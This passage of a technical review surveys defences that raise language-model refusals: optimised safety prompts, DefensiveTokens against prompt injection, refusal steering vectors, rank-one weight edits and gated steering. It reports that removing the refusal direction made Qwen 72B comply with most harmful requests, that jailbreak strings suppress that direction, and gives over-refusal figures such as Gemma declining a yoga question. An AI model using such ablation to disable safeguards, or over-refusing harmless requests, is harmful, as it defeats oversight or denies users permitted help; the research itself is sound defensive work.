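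| DRO | 137 | 88 | −4.89 [−8.15, −1.62] | −8.93 [−10.97, −6.91] |

The soft prompt and the free tokens each produced a candidate that clearly reduced both error rates, but the soft suffix did not. Dherin and colleagues tested the ten suffix candidates that came closest, and all ten reduced attack success but raised over-refusal by 1.05 to 1.89 points. None of those increases was statistically significant, so the suffix may have had no effect on harmless requests, but it didn't reduce refusals of them.

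The intervals are too narrow for predicting performance on new requests, because they cover the randomness in the model's answers over five runs but not the choice of the 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. A drop of four points amounts to a different outcome on about four requests in a hundred. The leading candidates also look a little better than they are, because the researchers chose them by their test results. A candidate counts as improving both rates even if the improvement is tiny, so one with no real effect would pass by luck about a quarter of the time if the two errors were independent. The 31 passes out of 65 for readable tokens are therefore a modest success.

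DRO's prompt did best on both measures, with 8.92% attack success and 10.66% over-refusal, slightly below the model's 11.59% over-refusal with no safety prompt. The best soft prompt from the Safety Operator had 15.55% over-refusal. Dherin and colleagues point out that a smaller share of DRO's candidates still performed well on the test set (64% compared with 91%) and that DRO performed badly at extreme values of ρ, with 61.53% over-refusal when ρ was 0. But an operator needs only one good prompt and can check it before release, so DRO, the older method, looks more useful on this test. The Safety Operator's advantage is that its loss works for ordinary tokens as well as soft prompts, so an operator without access to the model's embeddings can still paste in tokens that someone else has found.

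### A larger model and a longer prompt

With the original sentence, Gemma 3 4B already had an attack success rate of only 2.40%, or about 12 harmful answers in 500, but its over-refusal rate was 26.10%. The searches mostly improved over-refusal, where there was more room for improvement. Of 606 soft prompts tested, 380 did at least as well as the original on both rates. The soft suffix, now with 20 embeddings, also worked this time. Eight of its 16 candidates improved both rates, and the best cut over-refusal by 8.35 points [−10.62, −6.08] while attack success barely changed.

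The sentence's own contribution on the 4B model is unclear, because Dherin and colleagues report the same error rates without a safety prompt, 26.53% and 11.59%, for both the 4B and 1B models. Two models of different sizes are very unlikely to match to the second decimal place on both rates, so the match is probably a copying error.

A longer instruction of 275 words cut attack success on the 1B model to 4.60% without any optimisation, but the model then refused 44.56% of harmless requests. Optimising all of the instruction's roughly 380 embeddings produced eight soft prompts that reached the test set. Six of them raised over-refusal by 17 to 45 points, although they had looked like improvements on the selection data. They overfitted because the search adjusted ten times as many embeddings as it had for the short sentence, with no more training requests.

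All 18 candidates made of free tokens reduced over-refusal, by 8 to 22 points, but 15 of them also increased attack success. Readable tokens did better. One candidate reduced over-refusal by 13.18 points with almost no change in attack success, but the model still refused 31% of harmless requests.

### Other test sets

Dherin and colleagues then ran all 97 leading prompts from their own four searches on AdvBench and on part of XSTest, without retraining. They did not include DRO in these tests.

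On AdvBench, the attack success rate was 25.08% with no safety prompt and 16.03% with the original sentence. Of the 97 optimised prompts, 71 lowered the rate further. Soft prompts did best. All 11 lowered the rate further, with a median of 11.93%, but only one of these reductions was statistically significant.

The ranking reversed on XSTest. With the original sentence, attack success was already only 1.11%, but the model refused 44.09% of the safe questions. All 11 soft prompts raised this refusal rate, to a median of 52.91%, and all ten soft suffixes raised it further, to a median of 58.10%. Free tokens lowered it slightly, to a median of 41.04%, and three of the 11 improved both error rates, compared with only three of the 65 readable suffixes.

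The soft prompts that reduced refusals on one set of borderline questions increased them on another. Dherin and colleagues suggest that a fixed shift in the embeddings makes the model more sensitive to alarming words. That can't be the whole explanation, because a suffix made of ordinary tokens is just as fixed. Continuous embeddings also give the optimiser more freedom, so it may have fitted the soft prompts to the style of the training questions. Either way, an operator who tested a soft prompt only on questions like those used to train it could easily release one that causes more refusals than the sentence it replaced.

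### Learned tokens against prompt injection

Optimised embeddings have done better against prompt injection, a narrower problem in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for a user, such as a web page or an email. The user's request is harmless, and the model only has to keep following it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five embeddings for this purpose and placed them before the whole input (*Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*).

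They started from random numbers and left the model's weights alone. Half of the roughly 51,000 training examples were ordinary tasks, and the other half had an injected instruction in the data. The target answer y was always the one that the undefended model had given to the clean task. If t stands for the five embeddings and x for the input, the loss is

L = −log p(y | [t; x])

which falls as the model becomes more likely to answer as though the injection were absent. Training adjusted only about 20,000 numbers and took an hour on four A100 processors.

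The table shows averages over four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The first three columns give the success rate of ready-made injections on three benchmarks. AlpacaFarm tests a single injected command, TaskTracker has 31,000 varied examples, and InjecAgent tests agents that call tools. For the fourth column, the attacker optimised the injected text against the defended model. The last column is the share of ordinary answers that a grader preferred to GPT-4's.

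| | AlpacaFarm | TaskTracker | InjecAgent | Optimised attack | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 74.6% | 27.0% | 26.6% | 95.2% | 29.8% |
| Written warning | 58.5% | 27.2% | 33.3% | 97.9% | 27.4% |
| User's task repeated after the data | 68.4% | 11.0% | 12.8% | 99.8% | 29.9% |
| DefensiveTokens | 1.7% | 0.24% | 5.2% | 48.8% | 29.7% |
| Retraining the whole model | 0.0% | 0.20% | 0.6% | 28.8% | 28.1% |

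The five embeddings protected against ready-made injections nearly as well as retraining did, with almost no loss of answer quality. The written warning, which told the model not to follow instructions in the data, gave little protection on AlpacaFarm and seems to have made agents more vulnerable.

Chen and colleagues attribute the gap between words and embeddings to the size of the search space. In Llama 3.1 8B, the embeddings learned for DefensiveTokens were over a hundred times as large as those of ordinary words, measured by the sum of their absolute values, so probably no written text could have the same effect. The search for them worked better when it started from random numbers than from the embeddings of a written instruction. DRO's prompts, by contrast, stayed almost indistinguishable from their original wording.

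The position of the embeddings mattered even more. When Chen and colleagues trained five embeddings for the end of the input instead, no injection succeeded on AlpacaFarm, but the answer-quality score for Llama 3.1 fell from 28.5% to 5.1%. One embedding was enough for either Llama model, but Falcon3 7B still followed 70% of the injections with one embedding and 5% with five.

The optimised attack was a hard test because the attacker knew the learned embeddings and could calculate how to counter them. It succeeded about half the time on average, ranging from 25% on Llama 3.1 to 74% on Qwen2.5. Neither DRO nor the Safety Operator prompts were tested against this kind of attack, so their attack success rates may not stay low under one.

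DefensiveTokens also do nothing about a user who asks for something harmful, because their training target teaches the model to carry out the user's request, whatever it is, as if nothing had interfered. Chen and colleagues limit their claim to cases where the user is honest but the outside data can't be trusted.

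## Steering vectors that raise refusal

A steering vector usually takes no training, because the developer only averages activations that the model already produces and subtracts one average from another. By contrast, Chen and colleagues needed an optimiser and an hour on four A100 processors to train their DefensiveTokens. Unlike a written prompt, a steering vector requires access to the model's activations at run time.

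### From two sets of requests to one vector

Most recent work follows the recipe of Arditi and colleagues, with small changes:

1. Collect harmful and harmless requests. They used 128 of each, taking the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and kept another 32 of each for step 4.
2. Run the model on every request and record its activations at each layer, at the template tokens that follow the request. By then the model has read the whole request but has not started to answer.
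3. For each layer and token position, average the activations for the harmful requests, do the same for the harmless ones, and subtract the second mean from the first. Each result is a candidate for r.
4. Choose one candidate, with its layer and strength, by testing on the requests kept back.
5. While the model is running, add the vector at the chosen layer: h ← h + αr, where h is the activation of a token.

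In step 4, Arditi and colleagues estimated how likely the model was to refuse from the probability that its answer would start with a typical refusal word, such as the "I" of "I cannot". They kept a candidate vector only if adding it made such a start more likely than not on harmless requests, and if removing it barely changed the model's predictions for those requests. They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a vector might only make the word "I" more likely. Of the remaining candidates, they chose the one whose removal most reduced the model's estimated likelihood of refusing harmful requests. The search took about an hour for the largest models, and developers have to repeat it for each model. The best layer was about a quarter of the way through Llama 2 70B but more than three quarters of the way through Qwen 72B.

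They kept α at 1, which adds the full distance between the two means. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) instead tried a range of layers and strengths on validation requests and used the best combination. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) changes the first step, sorting requests by whether the model refused them instead of whether they were harmful.

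### The arithmetic in two dimensions

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the method. Suppose the mean activation is (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Then

r = (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0)

The second number is the same in both means, so it drops out. Now take a new request with the activation h = (1.2, 0.8), close to the harmless mean. With a strength of 0.5, steering gives

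h + 0.5r = (1.2, 0.8) + (1, 0) = (2.2, 0.8)

The first number is now above 2, the midpoint between the means, so the activation is closer to the harmful mean. The later layers will probably process it more like a harmful request, but whether the model refuses still depends on those layers.

Researchers can also remove the component of h along r, which they call directional ablation. They scale r to length 1, giving r̂ = (1, 0), and subtract as much of it as h contains:

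h − (r̂·h)r̂ = (1.2, 0.8) − 1.2 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8)

Removing the direction weakens refusals, so it is useful for testing what the direction does but not as a defence. It also doesn't return the activation to neutral, because it sets the first number to 0, and the harmless mean was 1.

Adding the whole of r moves a typical harmless request from (1, 1) to (3, 1), but it also moves a typical harmful request from (3, 1) to (5, 1), far beyond either mean. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) criticises plain addition for ignoring how much of the behaviour is already present, so the same strength can have different results in different contexts. Gated steering tries to correct this by setting the strength according to the activation.

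### From one pair of words to refusal

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) described an early version of the method, called activation addition, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They ran a model on a single pair of short texts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other at one layer, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it processed a new prompt. With a vector made from the word "weddings" and a blank, the 2019 model GPT-2-XL wrote about weddings in more than 90% of its continuations at the best layer, compared with about 2% without the vector.

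The effect on toxic language was much smaller. An automatic toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112 for OPT, an older Meta model, and from 0.114 to 0.108 for Llama 3 8B. Turner and colleagues studied topic, sentiment and toxicity, and were not trying to raise refusals.

A single pair of texts differs in many ways besides the intended one. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) used hundreds of pairs to average out the accidental differences. The two texts in each pair had the same multiple-choice question but ended in different answers, "A" or "B", one of which showed the target behaviour. The researchers recorded the activations at the answer letter, the only part of the text that differed, and averaged the difference in activations over all the pairs.

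On multiple-choice questions about refusal, adding the vector raised the average probability that Llama 2 13B gave to the refusing answer from 0.78 to 0.86. Subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.56. With a system prompt that asked for refusals, the probability was 0.95 without the vector and 0.92 with it added. When the smaller 7B model wrote free-form answers, GPT-4 rated them 4.62 out of 10 for refusal both with and without the vector.

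This failure may come from recording activations at the answer letter. The choice has already been made by then, so the vector may describe a letter that stands for refusing more than the decision to refuse a request. Arditi and colleagues recorded activations just before the answer, and their vectors did affect free-form answers.

### Whether the direction causes refusal

Any two sets of texts will have different mean activations, so the refusal direction might reflect only that harmful requests tend to mention weapons and fraud while harmless ones mention essays and sleep. To check this, Arditi and colleagues changed the activations directly in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families.

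Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction made the models comply with harmful requests more often. On HarmBench, the attack success rate against Qwen 72B rose from 8.5% to 78.0%. The requests had not changed, so the direction cannot be just a by-product of harmful wording.

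Further evidence comes from an experiment on Qwen 1.8B with a string of text that defeats the model's refusals when placed after a harmful request. Across 128 harmful requests, the string reduced the similarity between the activations and the refusal direction to about the level seen for harmless requests. A random string of the same length left the similarity high. The strength of the direction followed the model's refusals even though the requests stayed harmful, but the experiment covered only one model and one string.

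Adding the vector worked better on some models than on others. On the validation requests, it raised the average log-odds of a refusal opening to 7.7 (a probability above 99.9%) for Llama 3 8B, but only to 0.13 (about 53%) for Llama 3 70B. It is also unclear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues say it could stand for "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal, and Gemma's warning about yoga would fit that reading.

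### One direction or many

A model could have many directions that control refusal, even if any one of them is enough. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two findings from 2025 that complicate the single-direction account. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions that control refusal. A cone contains every mixture of a few basic directions with positive weights. Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness direction at the request and a separate refusal direction at the template tokens after it. Some jailbreaks suppress refusal while the activations still mark the request as harmful.

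*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* sorts refusals into 11 kinds and computes a vector for each. The vectors point in different directions, though the safety-refusal vectors are closer to one another than to the vectors for requests that are unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Adding any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusals and over-refusals. The choice of vector seems to affect mainly the style of the refusal, so an operator who wants more refusals may gain little from choosing a particular one.

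In October 2026, Wang and colleagues reported a test of how many directions an operator needs. They define a behaviour as t-dimensional if control improves as the number of directions rises to t and then levels off, both when adding the directions and when removing them. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, they compared the trained refusal of harmful requests with refusal in general, as when a system prompt tells the model to decline everything, including a question about nuclear fusion. For each kind of refusal, they used 200 contrasting pairs and extracted one, two, three or five directions by three standard methods. They counted a steered answer as a success only if it was coherent.

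One direction was enough to control safety refusals in both models, and extra directions added little. Different methods found different directions that worked about equally well, in agreement with Wollschläger and colleagues. Even five directions did not reliably control refusals in general. Removing the five directions from Llama left these refusals in place, while removing them from Qwen often made its answers incoherent. The direction for safety refusals also did little to stop general refusals.

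Wang and colleagues recorded activations at the end of the request for safety refusals, but at the end of a finished answer for general ones. The recording position may therefore explain some of the failure, as it may have for Panickssery and colleagues. Both models are also small.

Other evidence also suggests that an instruction to refuse can work without the refusal direction. After Arditi and colleagues removed the direction from Llama 2 7B, the attack success rate was 79.9% with no system prompt but only 22.6% with Meta's default safety prompt. The same prompt hardly helped Qwen 7B, where attack success was 75.5% with it and 79.2% with Qwen's own minimal prompt. If a written prompt and a vector work partly through different mechanisms, they might protect against different attacks, but that would need a direct test. In the multiple-choice experiment on Llama 2 13B, adding the vector to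 a prompt did not improve the results.

### Writing the direction into the weights

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, make the change permanent with a method called Rank-One Safety Injection (ROSI). They find the direction from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless requests and scale it to length 1, giving ŝ. Then they edit every matrix W whose output goes into the residual stream:

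W′ = W + αŝw̄ᵀ

Here w̄ is the average of the rows of W. For an input t, the output changes from Wt to

W′t = Wt + α(w̄·t)ŝ

The product w̄·t equals the average of the numbers in Wt, so the size and direction of the edit depend on the input. Suppose ŝ = (1, 0) and α = 0.1. If Wt is (3, 1), its average is 2 and the edit adds (0.2, 0). If Wt is (−3, 1), its average is −1 and the edit adds (−0.1, 0), which steers away from refusal. Abu Shairah and colleagues argue that the edit steers towards refusal for an average input. The formula does not guarantee this, but their results suggest that the overall effect is usually towards refusal.

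An edited model needs no steering software, but the operator can no longer switch the signal off for one conversation. The table shows results before and after the edit for six of the nine safety-trained models tested. The test set has 550 plain harmful requests and 512 harmless Alpaca instructions. WildJailbreak is a public set of jailbreaks, and MMLU is a general knowledge exam.

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | WildJailbreak attack success | MMLU score |
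|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 90.4% → 99.3% | 98.6% → 91.4% | 91.8% → 58.8% | 45.8 → 45.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 79.5% → 92.7% | 99.2% → 95.9% | 18.7% → 7.5% | 46.0 → 45.4 |
| Yi 6B | 81.3% → 99.5% | 99.6% → 97.7% | 89.4% → 44.6% | 61.6 → 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.8% → 100.0% | 100.0% → 99.0% | 90.7% → 36.7% | 71.8 → 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2% → 99.1% | 99.6% → 99.6% | 14.8% → 1.8% | 68.0 → 67.6 |
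| Qwen2.5 14B | 98.9% → 100.0% | 100.0% → 99.4% | 81.2% → 43.9% | 78.8 → 78.9 |

The edit helped most against jailbreaks, because most of the models already refused nearly all the plain harmful requests. More than 40% of the jailbreaks still worked on Qwen2.5 14B. MMLU scores changed by at most 0.6 points, but the smallest model's accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell by 4.4 points. The number of harmless requests that model failed to answer also rose, from about 7 to about 44 out of 512. The rise would probably be larger on borderline questions like those in XSTest.

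Abu Shairah and colleagues also edited the Dolphin models, whose developers had retrained them to ignore safety rules. These models refuse fewer harmful requests than the safety-trained ones, so the usual method may not find a useful direction. To address this, they put a safety prompt before the requests while recording activations and left it out afterwards. ROSI then raised refusals of harmful requests from 50.0% to 86.0% on a 3B Dolphin model, whereas without this step it lowered them to 33.6%. On an 8B Dolphin model, refusals of plain harmful requests rose from 65.8% to 100%, but 82.3% of a set of well-known jailbreaks still succeeded, down from 90.3%.

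### How the choice of examples changes the vector

If a safety prompt during recording can turn a harmful edit into a useful one, the choice of requests might matter too. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) proposed, for a geometric reason, taking the examples from the model's own safety training data. In the two-dimensional example, r crosses the midpoint line at a right angle, which is the shortest way across. They prove that, for the training data, the difference of means also crosses the boundary between refusals and compliance at a right angle if the activations form a suitably regular cloud and the boundary is flat and perpendicular to one of the cloud's main axes.

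They tested the idea on Tülu 3 8B, whose training data is public, and used Llama 3.1 8B as a control because it is not known to have trained on any of the same examples. For each of seven datasets, they computed one vector from 128 requests paired with refusals and 128 paired with helpful answers. They subtracted the vector on harmful requests to get compliance and added it on harmless ones to get refusals, trying many strengths. The table gives the share of requests on which at least one strength produced the intended change, averaged over the two directions.

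| Source of examples | In Tülu's training data | Tülu 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | yes | 99.0% | 96.0% |
| HH-RLHF | no | 97.7% | 93.5% |
| WildJailbreak | yes | 95.6% | 90.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | no | 92.9% | 79.4% |
| CoCoNot, rows left out of training | no | 92.8% | 88.7% |
| CoCoNot, rows used in training | yes | 92.4% | 86.7% |
| Do-Not-Answer | no | 73.0% | 66.7% |

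The source of the examples clearly matters, but there is only weak evidence that a model's own training data works best. Tülu's training data beat the other datasets by an average of 6.6 points on Tülu, but also by 9.0 points on Llama, which had apparently never seen it. The CoCoNot rows that Tülu trained on did no better than the rows left out of its training. Excluding the Do-Not-Answer dataset also shrinks the lead to 1.2 points on Tülu and 3.9 on Llama. Some datasets seem to provide better contrasts than others, whichever model is being steered.

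Most companies don't publish their training data, so Bodin and colleagues also tried to identify likely training examples from the probabilities a model gives to their text. Choosing the top 128 of each kind this way beat random selection by about one point on Tülu. On Llama it did worse every time, in one case reaching 49% compared with 94% for random selection. Random draws from all seven datasets together averaged 97% on Tülu and 94% on Llama, so a developer without the training data could reasonably mix several sources and skip the filtering.

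These scores allow a different strength for each request, whereas an operator using plain steering has to use one strength for all requests. With the vector from all seven datasets, Tülu typically began refusing the borderline questions in OR-Bench at a strength of 1, those in XSTest at 3 and ordinary Alpaca requests at 5. A weak setting would therefore block many harmless questions that sound dangerous, and a test on ordinary requests might not reveal this. The experiment doesn't show what strength would stop a harmful answer, because on harmful requests Bodin and colleagues only subtracted the vector.

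## Steering only when a request looks harmful

Plain steering adds the same vector to every request, so a vector strong enough to stop a jailbreak can also make the model refuse a harmless question. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng et al., 2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, with a refusal vector added to every request, resisted all the jailbreaks in a test of seven attack methods. But it answered only 4.0% of the safe questions in XSTest, down from 92.4% without the vector.

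Gated steering is meant to keep the protection without the extra refusals by reducing the steering strength to zero or nearly zero for harmless requests.

### A switch that compares activations

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, built an on/off gate called CAST. It uses a refusal vector v and a condition vector c, which represents the kind of request to refuse. The rule is

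h ← h + αv if sim(h, p) > θ; otherwise h stays the same

where p is the part of the activation h that lies along c, sim is the cosine similarity, and θ is a threshold. For example, if h = (3, 4) and c = (1, 0), then p = (3, 0) and the similarity is 9/(5 × 3) = 0.6. It is also 0.6 for h = (−3, 4), because p then becomes (−3, 0). So the formula measures how much of h lies on the line through c, but not which way it points.

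To find c, Lee and colleagues generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and paired each with an everyday Alpaca instruction. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of each prompt and took the direction that best captured the variation between the two groups. They then searched for the best layer and threshold, and for whether the gate should open above or below that threshold. For Hermes 2 Pro, a model with little safety training, the best gate opened when the activation's similarity to c at layer 7 was below 0.048, which means the activation had almost nothing in common with c.

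The check adds little computation. According to *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which uses CAST as a baseline, the check runs only while the model processes the prompt. If the gate opens, the vector stays on for the whole answer.

The table shows refusals before and after adding CAST, on 450 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones.

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
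| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B refused 76.2% of the harmful prompts and 2.0% of the harmless ones. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, as did those used to set the gate, so the results provide little evidence about other kinds of harmless requests.

Operators can also combine conditions, for example to refuse a request that matches either hate speech or legal advice. Reversing the comparison makes a model refuse everything outside a chosen topic, which could suit a health assistant. This worked on topics absent from the training prompts, such as gambling, but worked better when the permitted topic was very different from the others.

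### A gate that opens gradually

CAST adds either the whole vector or nothing. A ReLU gate can add any amount:

h ← h + α max(0, w·h + b) z

Here z is the steering vector, and w and b determine which activations are steered and how strongly. ReLU is the function max(0, ·), which replaces negative numbers with zero. If w = (1, 0) and b = −2, the activation (1.2, 0.8) scores −0.8 and gets no steering. The activation (3, 1) scores 1 and gets αz, and (4, 1) scores 2 and gets 2αz.

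*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) fits this gate to imitate a system prompt. Comparing activations for the same answer with and without the prompt showed that the prompt shifted them strongly at some tokens and barely at others. A plain steering vector can't reproduce this because it shifts the activations equally at every token.

In their method, Prompt Steering Replacement, the model first writes answers with the prompt present, and a grader keeps the coherent ones that show the intended behaviour. The researchers then remove the prompt and adjust w, b and z until the steered activations match those the prompt produced at the steered layer and all later layers. In another version, every layer has its own gate.

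The tests covered three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. The scores below are for Llama 3.2 3B, steered at a single layer, with the steering strength adjusted so that all methods gave equally coherent answers.

| Method | Trait score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Difference of means, constant strength | 46.1 |
| Vector trained to imitate the prompt, constant strength | 79.3 |
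| Vector and gate trained to imitate the prompt | 91.1 |

With a gate at every layer, the method outperformed the prompt slightly on two Llama models and by a wider margin on Qwen2.5 7B (83.9 to 71.6). It did less well with formatting instructions, such as writing a certain number of sections. Gemma 2 9B followed 85.7% of these when they were in the prompt, but at most 71.9% with steering alone. Heyman and Vandeputte conclude that a single direction per layer can't capture everything that some instructions do.

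They did not test refusals. Zheng and colleagues found that a safety prompt also shifts the activations of harmless requests towards refusal, so an accurate imitation of the prompt would copy its over-refusals. Training on answers that showed the trait was enough for the three traits, but a safety gate would probably also need examples of harmless requests where it should stay closed.

### From text to images and video

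*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) presents Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering (MARS), which uses a ReLU gate in models that accept images and video. MARS computes the refusal direction from text alone because unsafe images are harder to collect than unsafe text.

At first the direction treated almost any picture as harmful. In Gemma 3 4B, safe and unsafe images both had activations that pointed towards refusal, and steering at layer 10 made the model reject 96.4% of safe queries. D'Incà and colleagues therefore measured the average activation μ for randomly coloured images, which have no meaningful content, and subtracted it from h. If r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, the gate is

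max(0, r̂·(h − μ))

which is a ReLU gate with w = r̂ and b = −r̂·μ. After the subtraction, unsafe images moved towards the text requests that the model refused, and safe images towards those it accepted.

MARS also sets the strength automatically. It measures the distance from the activation to the average for accepted text requests and to the average for refused ones, then moves the activation by the smaller distance. Because it divides the gate's output by its length, the size of that output has no effect, and the ReLU acts only as an on/off switch. An image barely on the refusal side can therefore have its activation moved a long way, which makes the choice of μ important.

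D'Incà and colleagues report a 59.4% gain in refusals of video jailbreaks on Qwen3-VL. They tested five models and report that ordinary performance held up. They counted refusals by searching for phrases, which can miss other kinds of safe answer.

### A change that vanishes on harmless requests

Sheng and colleagues replace the gate with a matrix, Δ:

h ← h + λΔh

Δh is meant to be close to zero for harmless requests and close to the refusal vector r for harmful ones, so that a single strength λ suits both. To keep Δh near zero for harmless requests, the method uses the null space of their activations, which here means the directions at right angles to all of them.

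Suppose the harmless activations all lie on the line through (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The direction (1, −1) is at right angles to this line, so it is their null space. For any activation (a, b), the part along that direction is

P(a, b) = ((a − b)/2, (b − a)/2)

This is (0, 0) for every harmless activation. For the harmful mean from the earlier example, (3, 1), it is (1, −1). A second matrix then only has to turn (1, −1) into the refusal vector (2, 0). Together, the two steps give

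Δ(a, b) = (a − b, 0)

The harmful activation (3, 1) gets the full vector (2, 0), and the harmless activation (2, 2) gets nothing. A request whose activation is slightly off the line, at (1.2, 0.8), gets (0.4, 0), a fifth of what plain steering would add.

Real harmless activations have some component in almost every direction, so there may be no exact null space. Sheng and colleagues instead use the directions in which these components are smallest, then fit the second matrix by least squares, with a penalty on large values. A harmless request unlike any in the sample could still have a large component in those directions and trigger steering. The formula also lacks the max(0, ·) of a ReLU gate, so an unusual activation such as (1, 3) would be steered by (−2, 0), away from refusal.

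The results were nevertheless strong on all three models tested: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The table gives averages over the three. MATH and GSM8K are sets of mathematics problems.

| | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Safe XSTest questions answered | MATH accuracy | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 69% | 91% | 52% | 85% |
| Refusal vector, no gate | 0% | 27% | 13% | 22% |
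| CAST | 26% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| AlphaSteer | 4% | 89% | 51% | 86% |

AlphaSteer stopped nearly as many jailbreaks as the ungated vector, with almost no loss on the harmless tests. CAST scored zero on mathematics in all three models, even though it did well on XSTest. Sheng and colleagues attribute the zero scores to CAST's gate, which classified the problems as malicious and triggered refusals. They did not test larger models or ones trained to reason at length.

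### Separate directions for different harms

AlphaSteer pushes every harmful request towards the same refusal vector. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this may not be enough when a request combines several harms, such as fraud and a breach of privacy. Its method, CAM-Steer, has a separate direction for each of seven harm categories. For each category k, it also stores the average activations for unsafe examples (uₖ) and safe examples (sₖ), each scaled to length 1.

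When a request arrives, CAM-Steer scales its activation to length 1, giving z, and calculates

mₖ = z·uₖ − z·sₖ

A high value means the request is closer to the unsafe examples. The method converts this value into a risk score between 0 and 1, using cut-offs from examples set aside for this purpose. It then combines the category directions in proportion to their risk scores and rotates the activation towards the result. Each category has a maximum rotation angle. To get the actual angle, the method averages these maximums, weighted by risk score, and multiplies the average by the highest risk score.

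Suppose a request has risk scores of 0.8 for fraud and 0.4 for privacy, with maximum angles of 20° and 10°. The average angle, weighted by risk score, is (0.8 × 20° + 0.4 × 10°)/1.2, or about 16.7°, so the activation rotates by 0.8 × 16.7°, or about 13.3°. If every score is zero, the activation doesn't change. Because rotation preserves the activation's length, CAM-Steer avoids adding a vector so large that it dominates the original activation.

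The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B on 1,400 harmful requests, 200 from each category:

| | Requests handled safely |
|---|---|
| No steering | 72.4% |
| CAST | 69.1% |
| AlphaSteer | 77.1% |
| Plain steering vector, no gate | 87.1% |
| CAM-Steer | 92.7% |

The plain vector accounts for nearly three quarters of CAM-Steer's improvement on these requests, and the separate directions and the gate together added only 5.6 points. The gate should help mainly on harmless requests, where the researchers report that the model kept most of its usefulness. CAM-Steer also did best when requests combined two to five categories, but a request involving a harm outside the seven categories would trigger steering only if its activation happened to resemble one of them.

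AlphaSteer did much worse here than in its developers' own tests. Those tests used jailbreaks, while these requests came from BeaverTails, a set of harmful instructions in many categories. Baselines also often do worse when the developers of a competing method run them. AlphaSteer's near-perfect results on seven attacks don't guarantee similar protection on other harmful requests.

*GAPS* (2026) also makes steering selective, but by choosing which numbers in an activation to change. At each step of the answer, it changes a number only if its current value fits the unwanted concept better than the desired one. This reduced Gemma 3's toxic output from 6.52% to 0.48%, at a matched loss of ability.

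### Holding the model near its usual character

Some jailbreaks ask the model to play a character who would comply, such as a criminal. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues (2026) try to stop these jailbreaks by keeping the model close to its ordinary assistant character, without checking whether the request is harmful.

To find a direction for this character, they prompted three models to play 275 roles, from editor to ghost. They averaged the activations for each role and subtracted the mean over the roles from the model's average activation as an ordinary assistant. The result is the Assistant axis, v. Their method, activation capping, changes an activation only when its component along v falls below a threshold τ:

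h ← h − v min(v·h − τ, 0)

If v = (1, 0) and τ = 2, the activation (3, 1) stays the same and (1.2, 0.8) becomes (2, 0.8). Despite its name, the cap therefore sets a minimum for v·h. The rule is equivalent to adding v max(0, τ − v·h) to h, so it is a ReLU gate with w = −v and b = τ.

Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of 912,000 samples, which included ordinary answers and role-play. That value is close to the assistant's average, so the cap probably changes many ordinary answers slightly and role-play answers more. They capped 8 layers of Qwen 3 32B and 16 layers of Llama 3.3 70B because capping a single layer had little effect.

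The test used 1,100 combinations of a harmful character and a harmful question. Without steering, these jailbreaks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. Capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, puts the reduction at roughly 50% in a plain-language summary.

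After a 60% reduction from those starting rates, about 26% to 35% of the jailbreaks would still succeed. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and threshold based on results from these same tests, so the method may do somewhat worse on new ones. The four ability tests don't measure how often the model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous. The model might also be less willing to stay in character when a fiction writer wants a convincing villain.

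A more basic problem is that a threshold calibrated on English is too high for the other languages tested. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated the extraction for Qwen3 32B in 31 languages. In all 30 languages other than English, the model's ordinary state was below the English threshold, so the cap would change its normal behaviour, most of all in languages with little text online. The axes also differed, with cosine similarity to the English axis ranging from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish.

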